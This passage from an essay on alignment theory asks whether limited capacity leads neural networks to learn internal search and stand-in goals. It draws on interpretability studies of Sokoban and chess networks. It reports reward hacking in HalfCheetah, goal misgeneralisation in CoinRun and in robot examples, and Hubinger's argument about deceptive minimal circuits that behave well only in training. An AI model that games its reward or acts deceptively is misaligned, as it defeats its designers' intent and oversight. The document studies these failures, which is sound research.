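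They had more success transferring weights from colour photographs to house numbers. A network starting from random weights took about 20 passes through the house numbers to learn them. One that started with all the weights learned from photographs took a single pass, and it did equally well with compressed weights, which came from a genome network with roughly a hundredth as many parameters. The compressed weights had an advantage when only the first one or two of the nine layers were transferred. With the first layer alone, the network reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed weights. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch, probably because those layers were specific to the photographs.

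So compression kept features that were useful on a related task, and slightly improved those in the early layers. But it did not make the networks faster learners in general. On the photographs themselves, a newborn network started at a higher level but then followed the same learning curve as any other. In this experiment, the bottleneck mainly gave networks a head start on old tasks, rather than making them better at learning new things, as it does in Ngo's account.

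The most interesting result for the safety argument comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal. It earns reward for moving forward quickly and loses some for using force. Networks trained in the ordinary way often earned reward by making the animal tumble on its head or flip over and glide along on its back. Researchers call it reward hacking when a network earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Shuvaev and colleagues saw only conventional running when they used a genome network about five times smaller than the full one.

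They then increased gravity by half. The compressed network did poorly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts. The uncompressed one learned much more slowly, which the researchers attribute to its having to unlearn its odd way of moving. The capacity limit made behaviour more adaptable and closer to what the designers wanted, the opposite of what the third link predicts. However, the experiment covered only one task and four training runs, and the limit may have helped only because ordinary running is easier to compress than tumbling. The same limit might encourage unintended behaviour in tasks where that behaviour is simpler than the intended one.

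Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, disputes the idea that scarcity produced generality in evolution. He treats natural selection as a learning algorithm and the regulatory connections between genes as its parameters. Since large neural networks can generalise better than smaller ones, he expects organisms with more complex gene regulation to respond more generally to their surroundings. For example, an animal with a simple system might recognise the outline of a rattlesnake, while one with a richer system might recognise any kind of snake. Yeast should therefore cope with new conditions better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than yeast. Regulatory circuits that evolved long ago should also be more general than recent ones, because continued training can produce a second fall in error.

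Frank presents no new data, and much of the theory he relies on concerns gradient descent, whereas selection works without gradients. Multicellular organisms also differ from bacteria in many ways besides the complexity of their gene regulation, which weakens the comparison. Still, biologists could test his prediction, which is the opposite of what one would expect if limited room in the genome were the main source of generality. He also cites a 2008 study by Parter and colleagues, which found that circuits that evolved in varying environments could handle new environments, another hint that varied conditions matter more than limited storage.

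### Why people want things other than fitness

Evolution selects for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an individual's genes spread, including copies that relatives pass on. But people care about other things. Soares, the alignment researcher who moderated the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, uses this as his main analogy for how AI could go wrong. Our ancestors could not reason about fitness. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and for a long time this also spread their genes. When their descendants became able to reason about fitness, they kept eating and having sex for the same reasons as before, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

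Soares concludes that abilities generalise further than alignment does. He expects many kinds of training to teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because those lessons have a common logical structure. Nothing comparable leads a system to adopt the goals its developers intended, so its abilities can spread to new areas while its good behaviour breaks down. The argument does not depend on any limit on what the learner can store, so if it is right, it applies to large and small learners alike.

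The genome's small size does not look like a good explanation for why people ended up with the wrong goals. People have many separate drives, including hunger, thirst, sexual desire, disgust and attachment to their children. If the genome were short of room, we might expect it to contain one goal instead of many. "Spread your genes" is short in words but might take a great deal of DNA to build into a brain. In that case, the problem would be the difficulty of building the goal rather than a lack of room.

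Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, explains what that difficulty might be. To wire a fear response to the idea of death, the genome would have to specify which neurons represent that idea. But each brain learns the idea for itself, so the genome cannot specify those neurons in advance. Turner concludes that the genome cannot contain a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death, cheating on a partner or seeking power. It can connect a circuit to the eyes, because it determines where the nerves from the eyes go. A simple detector for cute faces could therefore be innate, and could trigger a reward that helps a person learn to care about children.

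Turner argues that brains don't develop similarly enough for an idea to end up in a predictable place, because the brains of people born blind organise themselves very differently. If caring about others depended on a circuit checking one fixed location, people born blind would not care about others. He put the chance that evolution had found some other way to detect thoughts about people at under 4%. After a conversation with Ngo, he raised his estimate for genetic access to several such mental events to about 8%, and later lowered it to 3%.

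Readers proposed two ways round the obstacle. Animals regulated hunger, temperature and mating long before they had complex brains, so evolution could have connected new brain circuits to these older systems instead of starting from the senses. Alternatively, an innate circuit could roughly match a learned one at a critical stage of development, before the learned one takes over. This may be how young birds imprint on the first suitable moving thing they see. Both proposals help explain how genes could produce quite sophisticated desires, but neither gives the genome direct access to an abstract idea such as fitness.

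If Turner is broadly right, a larger genome would not have helped, because even unlimited room for instructions would not have let evolution specify which neurons to connect. Soares's observation that our ancestors could not reason about fitness supports this, since for most of human evolution the brain had no concept of fitness to connect anything to. The wrong goals would then come from the indirect way genes shape a mind, one of the obstacles Ngo had listed, rather than from a limit on storage.

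### How far people have strayed

Some people think the mismatch is smaller than this story suggests. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* points out that many people want children as well as sex. They stop using contraception to have them, and some go through IVF, which involves no sexual pleasure. The post suggests that selection may have produced this desire for children, because people who wanted only sexual pleasure would have left few descendants once they learned to avoid pregnancy. It also notes that most people would refuse a life of perfect bliss if it meant killing everyone else.

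A reader replied with the example of sperm donation. A man can have hundreds of children through a clinic or by private arrangement while giving up very little, and almost no man does. Someone with two children who could have had 200 passes up a hundredfold increase in reproductive success. By comparison, the reader estimated an advantage of about 5% for the genetic changes that let adults digest milk, which are the largest known in recent human evolution. Birth rates in many places are also too low to maintain the population.

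The two sides judge people's goals by different standards. Those goals are a reasonable substitute for fitness if the standard is whether people still reproduce after inventing contraception, but a very poor one if it is whether people take the best opportunities to spread their genes. The second standard fits the definition of a stand-in goal better. Wanting to raise a few children closely tracked fitness until new technology offered another way to have descendants. Soares similarly points out that people who understand evolution well don't want to rewire their brains so that they enjoy food only as a means to reproduce.

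Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, thinks the whole comparison is mistaken. (The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for the moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly spread far beyond its training.) Goal misgeneralisation happens when a single system meets a new situation after training, but modern people were not trained in the Stone Age and then moved to a modern city. Each person's brain learns throughout their life from the world they live in, so in Pope's terms, ancient and modern humans are different training runs.

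Whether this objection succeeds depends on what counts as the trained system. If it is an adult's mind, Pope is right, because that mind formed in the modern world. If it is the genome, including the rewards and ways of learning it builds into a brain, then evolution shaped the system in one environment and that system, largely unchanged, now operates in another. But the second reading narrows the analogy, because it compares evolution to training a learning procedure that must then learn nearly everything itself before it can do anything useful.

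Pope also gives a different explanation of why human abilities grew so quickly. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most animals, almost everything the brain learned is lost at death, but human culture preserves some of it. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, he calculates, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than evolution could add it to the genome. The rates are guesses, but a large gap would remain even if they were wrong by a factor of a hundred. On this view, the genome bottleneck may have helped produce brains that learn well, but human abilities grew quickly because culture let people pass on knowledge without storing it in the genome.

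### How gradient descent differs

None of the obstacles that Ngo combined exists in the same form when developers train a neural network.

| Obstacle | In evolution | In ordinary training of a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Getting knowledge in | What parents learn does not change the genes they pass on | Gradient descent turns errors on the data directly into changes to the parameters |
| Getting knowledge out | Genes guide the growth of a brain, which then has to learn | The network runs on the trained parameters themselves |
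| Storage | About a billion bits, by Shuvaev and colleagues' estimate | More than three trillion bits for a model with a trillion parameters |

Only the shortage of storage has a clear counterpart in language models, because even three trillion bits are too few to store the text used in pretraining. Ngo thought the burden of a large genome was probably not the main reason for the bottleneck in people. Gradient descent stores many of the facts from the training text in a language model's parameters, so the model does not have to rediscover them each time someone uses it. Ngo had this difference in mind when he suggested that AI systems could know more than people while being less agentic.

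Pope argues that to recreate the human case, an AI developer would have to build a learner inside the training process with an objective that made no reference to human values, give it about a billion times more computation than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. He considers this a foolish way to build AI even for someone who cares only about performance. Earlier attempts at training one learning process inside another used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner process than in the outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance with almost no inner computation.

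In-context learning comes somewhat closer to the human case. A model normally loses what it worked out from one input when it starts on another, much as an animal's knowledge is lost when it dies. But the model starts each input with everything gradient descent has stored in its parameters. Pope worries more about training new models on text written by earlier ones, which resembles the way culture passes on knowledge. He thinks this feedback could move AI systems away from human values, but that developers can probably manage the risk.

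Turner's obstacle also has a counterpart in AI. Before training starts, a developer who wants a system to value trees can't say which parts of the network will represent them. But the developer can keep correcting the network after it has learned what a tree is, because gradient descent can change the parameters behind any behaviour that appears in training. Evolution has no such way to correct a person who uses a condom. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope advises developers not to reward AI systems for bad actions. That would not have prevented the failure in CoinRun, where the agent learned to run to the end of the level although nobody had rewarded it for missing the coin.

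## Whether a limited model comes to search for solutions itself

Two years before Ngo described his bottleneck, Hubinger and colleagues called the indirect route from DNA to brain an "information funnel". They thought it pressured evolution to compress the brain's structure, which might favour brains that work out what to do as situations arise. They saw no such funnel in deep learning, but they expected a model's limited size to create a similar pressure, which might favour a learned optimiser.

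On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called the definition of an optimiser that he and his colleagues use "very mechanistic". A network counts as an optimiser only if it searches for solutions internally, so behaving as if it had a goal is not enough. The definition does not cover where the network's objective comes from.

### Why a search can be shorter than a list

Suppose a network is trained to output a route through a single large maze. It could store the route as a list of turns, which takes 1,000 bits if the route passes 1,000 junctions with two ways on from each. It could instead contain a search procedure, such as "take the first passage you haven't tried, and at a dead end go back to the last junction". If that procedure takes 600 bits to write down (a made-up figure), it is shorter than the list, and it would also solve any other maze. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that if the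 pressure towards short descriptions is strong enough, training on a single maze might produce a network that can solve any maze.

They expect the effect to be strongest when situations differ in detail but share a structure. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but the same strategy of looking ahead through possible moves, using rules of thumb to decide which are worth examining, works in all of them. Noughts and crosses needs no search, because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. Search wouldn't help with random labels either, because they have no structure.

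However, the maze example compares search only with the longest alternative. A network can also use heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work, such as "prefer passages that lead towards the exit". In chess, a few thousand heuristics can fit within a storage limit that rules out a complete table of positions, and they run faster than a search. The argument therefore works only if search is shorter than a good set of heuristics, which is much harder to establish.

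Limited capacity favours compact solutions, because a small model has to get as much performance as it can from its size, but it could also keep the model from learning to search. A larger model can represent more algorithms, while a small one may not have room to generate options, predict their results and compare them, as search requires. Gradient descent must also be able to reach such a mechanism through small improvements, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that much of it may have to be in place before it helps at all.

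The forum version of their argument called the range of algorithms a model can represent its "algorithmic range". A commenter pointed out that this differs from capacity, since a lookup table can have a lot of capacity but only one algorithm. One author agreed that the term was meant a little more broadly, but replaced it with "model capacity" in the paper to avoid confusing machine learning researchers. The distinction is useful here because, if both effects are real, the model most likely to search would have little room to store answers but plenty of room to compute them, and making a model smaller reduces both kinds of room.

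### A toy model of when search pays

Hubinger and colleagues give a second argument, based on the variety of situations in training. Their toy model measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, and there are N kinds of situation, each of which requires a completely different policy. Training can spend its bits in two ways. It can tune the network's responses to each kind of situation, in which case it has to divide the bits among all N. Or it can build a search procedure that contributes x bits of its own in whatever situation the network meets. If building that procedure costs f(x), the total for each situation is

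(P − f(x)) / N + x,

and the model assumes that training chooses the x that makes this total largest.

The paper leaves f unspecified. Suppose P is 100 and f(x) = x²/16, so building a search procedure twice as powerful takes four times as much of P. The best x is then 8N until N = 5, when building the procedure uses all of P.

| Kinds of situation | Best x | Cost of building the search | Total per situation | Total with no search |
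|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 104 | 100 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 58 | 50 |
| 5 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 20 |

The share of the training budget that goes to search rises from 4% with one kind of situation to 100% with five. Tuned responses get weaker as training covers more kinds of situation, but the search procedure can be used in full in every one. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with plants and animals. Evolution tuned the behaviour of plants directly, and that behaviour had to be simple to work across so many conditions. Animals with nervous systems can adapt their behaviour to their current situation.

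The formula limits training but not storage. In it, greater variety favours search, which fits the finding of Raventós and colleagues that transformers learned a general method only when they trained on enough tasks. The one capacity limit that Hubinger and colleagues mention in connection with the formula reduces search. They note in a footnote that x has a maximum, because the network has only so much computing power when it runs. If that maximum were 10 in the example with five kinds of situation, training would put 6.25 bits into search and the other 93.75 into tuned responses, for a total of 28.75 per situation instead of 40.

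Commenters on the forum version questioned two of the model's assumptions. The first is that building a search procedure takes the same resources whatever the value of N, on the grounds that optimisation "looks the same regardless of what environment it is applied to". One commenter thought this was plainly false for any realistic optimiser, including a human. A good optimiser relies on knowledge about its environment, and it has to contain that knowledge to use it. Some problems are hard in general but easy when they have a particular structure, such as finding the longest path through a network of one-way streets, which is easy if no route leads back to where it started.

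One of the authors replied that the difficulty of building an optimiser would vary somewhat, but that environments would differ mostly in how much optimisation they needed. The commenter had the opposite intuition, and neither offered evidence. The result depends heavily on which of them is right. If the difficulty in the example grows in proportion to N, so that f(x) = N x²/16, the best x is 8 whether there are one, two or five kinds of situation. Search still accounts for a growing share of the total, because tuned responses get weaker, but greater variety no longer makes training produce a more powerful search.

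Another commenter questioned whether each situation needs its own policy. The language model GPT-2 did well on many tasks with a single policy, predicting the next word. When tasks overlap like this, training on one also improves the others, so dividing the budget by N understates how much training each task effectively gets.

Training data might also favour search because people often plan. A network that predicts what people do or write may need to model their planning, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could reuse the same machinery to plan for itself, though they regard this as speculative. A commenter tested this reasoning by replacing "optimisation" with other words, noting that being able to reason about photosynthesis does not enable a system to photosynthesise, and that a system that can reason about arithmetic may still use different machinery to do a sum.

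### Could heuristics do everything that search does?

The commenter who objected to the fixed cost also doubted that difficult tasks require search. Hubinger and colleagues had written that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like one. The commenter expected that a large enough network with enough training could instead play well using a very large bundle of heuristics, and suspected that even if a chess network did contain a search, a larger network trained the same way would not.

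This prediction implies that networks search because they lack room for enough heuristics, which agrees with the claim that a capacity limit favours search. It also implies that the problem should lessen as models grow. Hubinger and colleagues' point about the range of algorithms suggests instead that larger models are more likely to search.

Another commenter replied with a game designed to defeat heuristics. It begins with an empty string. On each turn a player adds A or B to the end, and the SHA-256 function then converts the result into a scrambled string of 256 bits. The first player wins if the first bit is 1 after ten turns. There is no known way to predict the scrambled string except by computing it, so a player cannot learn rules of thumb for good moves and has to try them out.

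This version has only 1,023 positions in which someone has to move, so a player could still memorise it. The commenter's alternative, with a single player and a random starting string, has far too many positions to memorise. A player who picks letters blindly wins half the time. A player who computes the results of all eight combinations of the last three moves loses only when all eight fail, about once in 256 games.

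The first commenter conceded the point for such games and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not define "realistic". The game shows that heuristics cannot always replace search, but it has none of the regularities that a heuristic could use, whereas chess, programming and running a business have plenty. The other commenter suggested machine learning as a realistic task that seems hard to do without search, though the two disagreed about whether following a gradient counts as searching.

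Search generalises well to new situations only if the network can correctly identify its options, predict their consequences and judge how good those consequences are. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, was given the rules of each game, so its built-in search could rely on perfect predictions. Systems for the video games Dota and StarCraft had no such simulator to plan with, and their developers did not use built-in search. A network that has to learn how its environment works may search competently but rely on wrong predictions, so search alone doesn't secure the second link of the chain.

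Whether a model searches for solutions or relies on heuristics also affects how far the safety argument applies. The commenter thought training might produce broadly capable systems that are not made of "two clean parts", an objective and a set of abilities. People are an example, since most don't pursue one fixed objective. Such a system might be more or less dangerous than a learned optimiser, but it would have no single objective for researchers to find.

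### Short to write down but slow to run

A search procedure has a short description because most of the work happens when the network runs. In the maze example, a network that has stored the route reads out 1,000 turns. If the search procedure takes the wrong passage at half the junctions, and each wrong passage runs for 20 squares before a dead end, it makes 20,000 extra moves going in and coming back. Because of this extra computation, Hubinger and colleagues expected a penalty on running time to work against learned optimisers.

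*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a forum post from August 2022, argues that the second effect is the important one in practice. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than a computer's, so a short program that searches seems natural to them. An extreme example is sorting a list by shuffling it until it is in order. This program is about as short as a sorting program can be, but it needs 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items, whereas an ordinary method needs at most 45 comparisons.

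Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters to get the best output within a fixed computing budget. In the post's example, the network can perform at most 50 operations in a row, each made up of 100 million multiplications and additions, and can hold 100 kilobytes of intermediate results. If evaluating one option takes five operations in a row, the network can evaluate ten options one after another (more if it works in parallel), but then has no operations left to use the results. It might produce better answers by using the same operations for heuristics. As the author added in the post's discussion, gradient descent also doesn't select directly for short descriptions. It favours small parameters, which is a different kind of simplicity, as noted in an earlier comment on double descent.

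The post had quoted Wentworth's claim that training favours search, but Wentworth objected to its definition of search. The post counts a process as search if it evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best. Wentworth called this "brute force search" and said he used the term more broadly, for any process that accepts a problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it. People spend most of their effort on a hard problem breaking it into parts and looking for analogies, and they test few complete solutions. The post's author agreed that people might consider only a few dozen possibilities, but for that reason would not call their reasoning "very search-like".

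Search need not be slow under Wentworth's definition, so the objection about running time is much weaker. But a general problem-solver that uses abstractions and analogies is much more elaborate than a loop that tries one option after another, and it is far from obvious that it has a short description. The post's author knew of no explicit evidence that a network can represent a search with a simple objective more compactly than a bundle of heuristics. Another commenter thought networks probably combine the two, learning many heuristics and using them to make a search efficient.

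The post's argument is mainly about search inside a single pass through the network. It applies much less to a language model that writes out its reasoning, because the model can try an idea, reject it and try another in the text.

### Would a limit on computing steps make a model safer?

If description length favours search and running time discourages it, developers might try to prevent dangerous learned optimisers by penalising slow computation. Researchers also hoped that a strong enough penalty would favour systems that always behave well over systems that behave well only during training, which would have to spend time checking whether training was still going on. Hubinger and colleagues had conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem cannot be a learned optimiser. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates without loops, so its size measures the total amount of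 computation.

In a later post, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger argued that such a limit would not guarantee safety. By "deceptive" he meant a system that does well in training and then generalises in a harmful way. His argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit first learns a policy from data and then runs it. A task of this kind might be "classify this picture, given these labelled examples".
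2. Suppose that on at least one of those tasks, the policy it learns is deceptive.
3. Combine all the tasks into one large task that begins by selecting one of them at random.
4. The smallest circuit for the large task is the same circuit as before, so on that one task it still produces a deceptive policy.

The penalty applies to the whole circuit, and the fastest method of searching for a policy may not find the policy that runs fastest. A developer who selects for fast computation can therefore still get a system that searches for solutions by another standard, such as simplicity. Hubinger called this a problem of "forwarding the guarantee", but thought that a penalty on running time might still be part of a solution.

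The conclusion depends on the first two assumptions. One commenter questioned why the smallest circuit would learn a policy when it could contain the right one from the start. The commenter argued that people use machine learning to recognise pictures because they can't write the program directly, but that such a program would run faster. Hubinger answered that storing a separate solution for every task takes more space as tasks are added, while a learning procedure stays the same size. For instance, it seems hard to find the lowest points of a large enough set of mathematical functions faster than by some form of gradient descent. The commenter accepted that a table of stored solutions would eventually do worse than learning, but still expected good heuristics to do better.

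Another commenter noticed that the proof doesn't rely on any property of deception. The same steps show that whatever the circuit does on one of the original tasks, it also does on the combined task. The proof therefore shows that a problem found in a set of tasks would also occur in a single task, but it gives no reason to think the problem exists.

The post also quotes Ortega and colleagues, who wrote that an agent can spontaneously learn how to learn when its capacity is bounded and a single process generates all its data, and that developers cannot easily control what it learns this way. In the experiments on in-context learning, limited capacity was only one of several possible causes.

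### Heuristics in language models

Researchers can now investigate these questions by examining trained networks as well as by argument. In language models, they have found patchworks of heuristics even for tasks with a short exact rule. Nikankin and colleagues found a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic, and *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports something similar for comparing measurements. To decide whether 3 kilometres is more than 500 metres, a person can convert both to metres and compare. The paper defines a heuristic as a cue that helps predict the model's answer but doesn't fully implement that rule. "The larger number is more" would be one such cue, and "kilometres are more than metres" another. A model that weighs two cues like these together can get most comparisons right without any conversion.

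The paper cautions that its methods give a simplified account of the models' answers and do not identify a unique mechanism. Converting units doesn't require search, so the result is not direct evidence against learned search. But it counts against the assumption that training will find a compact procedure when one is available. If language models use a patchwork where a two-step rule would do, then having a short description is evidently not enough to ensure that gradient descent finds a procedure, and this applies to search too.

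### A network that plans its moves

The clearest evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards, with no built-in planner or model of the rules. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, using the same weights each time.

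The researchers first trained very simple classifiers with 160 parameters each to predict, from the network's activity at one square, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they changed when the first route would not work. When the researchers made the network wait five moves before acting, its plans improved as it kept computing.

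To test whether these plans controlled the network's behaviour, Bush and colleagues altered them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the network's activity to represent the long route. Doing this in the last layer made the player take the long route in 98.8% of attempts, and made it push a box along the long route in 80.6%. Changes of similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively. The network also formed plans in levels with more boxes and targets than the training levels had, so its planning generalised to at least some new situations.

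Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a closely related network. Some of its channels (maps of activity over the board) each stand for movement in one direction:

1. Activity first appears next to the boxes and targets.
2. Small sets of weights then extend it square by square, usually in a straight line, with turns when the way is blocked.
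3. A wall produces negative activity, which spreads back along the path and erases it, so that another path can take over.
4. If two paths compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the other.

When the researchers wiped the memory of the 59 channels that carry plans, the share of puzzles the network solved dropped by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they wiped the other 37 channels. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but making the weights that extend a path 1.4 times as strong enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level. The researchers found the same kinds of mechanism in four other networks they trained separately.

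This design suits the argument about compression. A rule such as "extend the path one square to the right" has to be stored only once, because the network applies the same weights to every square and reuses them over time. But this repetition comes from the developers' choice of architecture, not from a shortage of parameters. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a version that doesn't repeat its layers within a move, and in another type of network, so this design isn't essential for planning.

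Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that learned optimisers that act in an environment exist. There is a good case that their network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since it builds possible plans, evaluates them and acts on the one it rates best. It does not meet Wentworth's broader standard, because its method solves only one kind of problem.

The objective the network uses in planning also differs slightly from its training reward. The reward falls by 0.1 for every step, but the activity that represents a plan includes no penalty for length. The network usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects a box to its target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues were able to use this to make it take the longer one. They call the difference benign, but it shows that a network can learn to search without copying the objective it was trained on.

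### A chess network with both

Chess networks also contain look-ahead, but mixed with heuristics that sometimes override it. The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a conventional search. The network is trained to predict which moves the search will examine most, so it has to compress the results of a search into a single pass. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines a version with about 109 million parameters and 15 layers. Building on work by Jenner and colleagues, Cruz replaced the network's activity at one square with its activity from a slightly different position, and measured how much less the network favoured the right move.

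Squares that matter only for the player's later moves affected the network's choice of first move. The network processed some information about positions up to the seventh move ahead, counting both sides' moves, and this seemed close to its limit. It also considered more than one line of play, and disturbing the squares needed for one line often led it to choose the other. But the mechanism varied with the type of position. One component that was important when the opponent immediately recaptured on the same square mattered much less in other positions, and some components behaved differently when checkmate was near. A single compact search procedure would presumably treat these cases more similarly.

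Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same network can work out the right move and then not play it. They passed each layer's activity through the network's output stage to see which move it would have produced from that layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer already favoured the winning move, but the network's final output was a different move. When they repeated the tests by Jenner and colleagues, they found that look-ahead was working in these positions too.

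In 87.3% of these "forgotten" puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. The later layers increasingly favoured safe play, which is usually sensible but is wrong when a sacrifice wins by force. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity to counter this, it found the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The part of the network that predicts the winner had rated the position after the right move higher in 97% of them.

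A network with a search mechanism may therefore still act on heuristics, which makes it harder to infer that the network pursues the search's objective. The failures also show that a network can have abilities that don't appear in its behaviour. Sandmann and colleagues brought out most of these abilities with a fairly small intervention.

None of these studies was designed to test whether a smaller network is more likely to search. The Sokoban and chess networks are far too small to store an answer for every position. That rules out a lookup table but not heuristics, and the chess network shows how large a part heuristics could still play. A direct test would train networks of several sizes on the same Sokoban levels and apply Bush and colleagues' classifiers and interventions to each. If the commenter on the 2019 paper was right, planning should disappear in the largest networks. Bush and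 colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment, and Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimise for a goal.

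## Which goal a limited model learns when several fit the training

The Sokoban network never learned to penalise longer plans, because it usually took the shorter path anyway. Gradient descent adjusts a network based on its actions, so if two goals lead to the same actions in every training case, they get the same reward and the data don't determine which one the network learns.

In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that maximises lamplight and one that maximises button presses both press as often as they can. The reward arrives only after the delay, so a person studying the records could work out that it comes from the lamp. But training keeps any behaviour that scores well, so the agent may end up with the wrong goal even when the data are enough to identify the right one.

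Goals that all fit the training can lead to different behaviour once the agent has new options. A cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors would do well in training, but it would scatter the dust again if it could, so that it had more to sweep. A robot whose goal is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner might start vacuuming up the soil in a plant pot.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that many more stand-in goals than intended ones fit the training data, so most learned optimisers that do well in training will have a stand-in goal. That conclusion would follow if training selected at random from the goals that fit. Training doesn't select at random, so the outcome depends on which goals it tends to produce, and a capacity limit may change that.

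### Short goals and fast goals

Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for short descriptions to favour stand-in goals, because there are so many of them that some are likely to be simpler than the intended goal. The intended goal needs an especially long description if the learner's input contains little information about it. For example, to make early humans care about spreading their genes, evolution would have had to build a model of DNA into the brain, whereas food and pain relate directly to the senses.

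A limit on running time also favours stand-in goals, because some are quicker to apply. A child who dislikes pain has an immediate reason to avoid stubbing a toe, whereas one who cared only about spreading its genes would first have to work out that the injury slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Suppose an agent has 1,000 computing steps to choose a plan. If judging a plan takes 50 steps by the intended goal and five by a stand-in, the agent can compare 20 plans using the intended goal or 200 using the stand-in. The stand-in may then lead to better results even by the intended standard. Langosco and colleagues cite 2010 work by Singh and others, who found that agents with limited experience or computation often earn more of the true reward when they train on a stand-in for it.

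Hubinger and colleagues therefore call a penalty on running time "a double-edged sword". The penalty makes a learned optimiser less likely to appear, but one that does appear is more likely to have a stand-in goal.

They reach a similar conclusion about model size. A model too small to represent the intended goal can only approximate it. They call large capacity "both a blessing and a curse" because it makes this kind of error less likely but makes a learned optimiser more likely to emerge.

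The order of learning may also affect which goal a model learns. A robot that pursues a stand-in goal, such as collecting dust, has to predict how its actions affect the dust. Pursuing the intended goal also requires knowing how dust relates to what its owners want. Because gradient descent builds a network in small steps, Hubinger and colleagues expect it to produce a network that competently pursues stand-in goals first, and perhaps one that pursues the intended goal later.

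### A comparison in bits

These arguments mostly concern training in which the goals agree. Developers can also include cases where the goals differ, and correcting the model on those cases can reverse the shorter goal's advantage.

Suppose that the intended goal takes 40 bits to write down and a stand-in takes 15. Training contains 1,024 cases with two possible actions in each, and the stand-in gives the wrong action in k of them. A model with the stand-in goal can still get every case right if it stores the exceptions. It takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to pick out one case, and the model then does the opposite of what the stand-in recommends. The total is

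stand-in with exceptions = 15 + 10k bits.

With two corrections, the stand-in and its exceptions take 35 bits, still fewer than the intended goal's 40, but a third correction brings the total to 45. In general, the intended goal is shorter once the number of corrections, k, is greater than (40 − 15) divided by the number of bits each exception takes. If training contains a million cases, each exception takes about 20 bits, so two corrections are enough to make the intended goal shorter.

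The exceptions must not share a short rule. If ten corrections happen to occur in rooms with blue walls, the model can store "in blue rooms, do the opposite". If that clause takes 12 bits, the stand-in plus the clause takes 27 bits and is again shorter than the intended goal.

A capacity limit can favour either the intended goal or the stand-in. The table shows the case of ten unrelated corrections, where the stand-in and all its exceptions take 115 bits.

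| Room for the goal | Intended goal (40 bits) | Stand-in with ten exceptions (115 bits) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | Does not fit | Does not fit | The stand-in with one exception, and nine mistakes |
| 60 bits | Fits | Does not fit | Only the intended goal gets every case right |
| 1,000 bits | Fits | Fits | The preferences of training decide |

A limit between 40 and 115 bits therefore pushes the model towards the intended goal, while a limit below 40 bits rules that goal out. Each unrelated correction widens this helpful range by ten bits. With only two corrections, no limit helps, because the stand-in and its exceptions take fewer bits than the intended goal.

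A large model has room to memorise the exceptions. If training strongly favours short solutions, the model will still learn the intended goal, which takes 40 bits rather than 115. But training may produce whichever solution the model reaches first, as Song and Ye found with division. A large model could then learn the stand-in goal early, memorise the ten exceptions and have no errors left to correct. In that case, a smaller model would be safer.

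Developers also have to rule out more than one stand-in. If the intended goal takes 40 bits to specify, there are about a trillion shorter strings, and that number doubles with each bit added to the goal. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues think it would be very difficult, though not impossible, to rule out every simpler stand-in for a complicated goal. However, one training case can rule out many stand-ins. If each case ruled out half of those remaining, 40 cases would leave about one. The hardest stand-ins to rule out are those that differ from the intended goal only in rare situations, which developers may not think to include.

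### Pointing to a goal the model already knows

A capable model may not need 40 bits to specify the intended goal, because what it has learned about the world may already include that goal. A language model learns a great deal about what people mean by their requests, since this helps it predict how others respond. If the model has a million concepts and one of them is "what the user wants", its goal could refer to that concept. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits, however complicated the concept is. The intended goal is then only five bits longer than the stand-in, and becomes the shorter of the two if the stand-in needs a single ten-bit correction.

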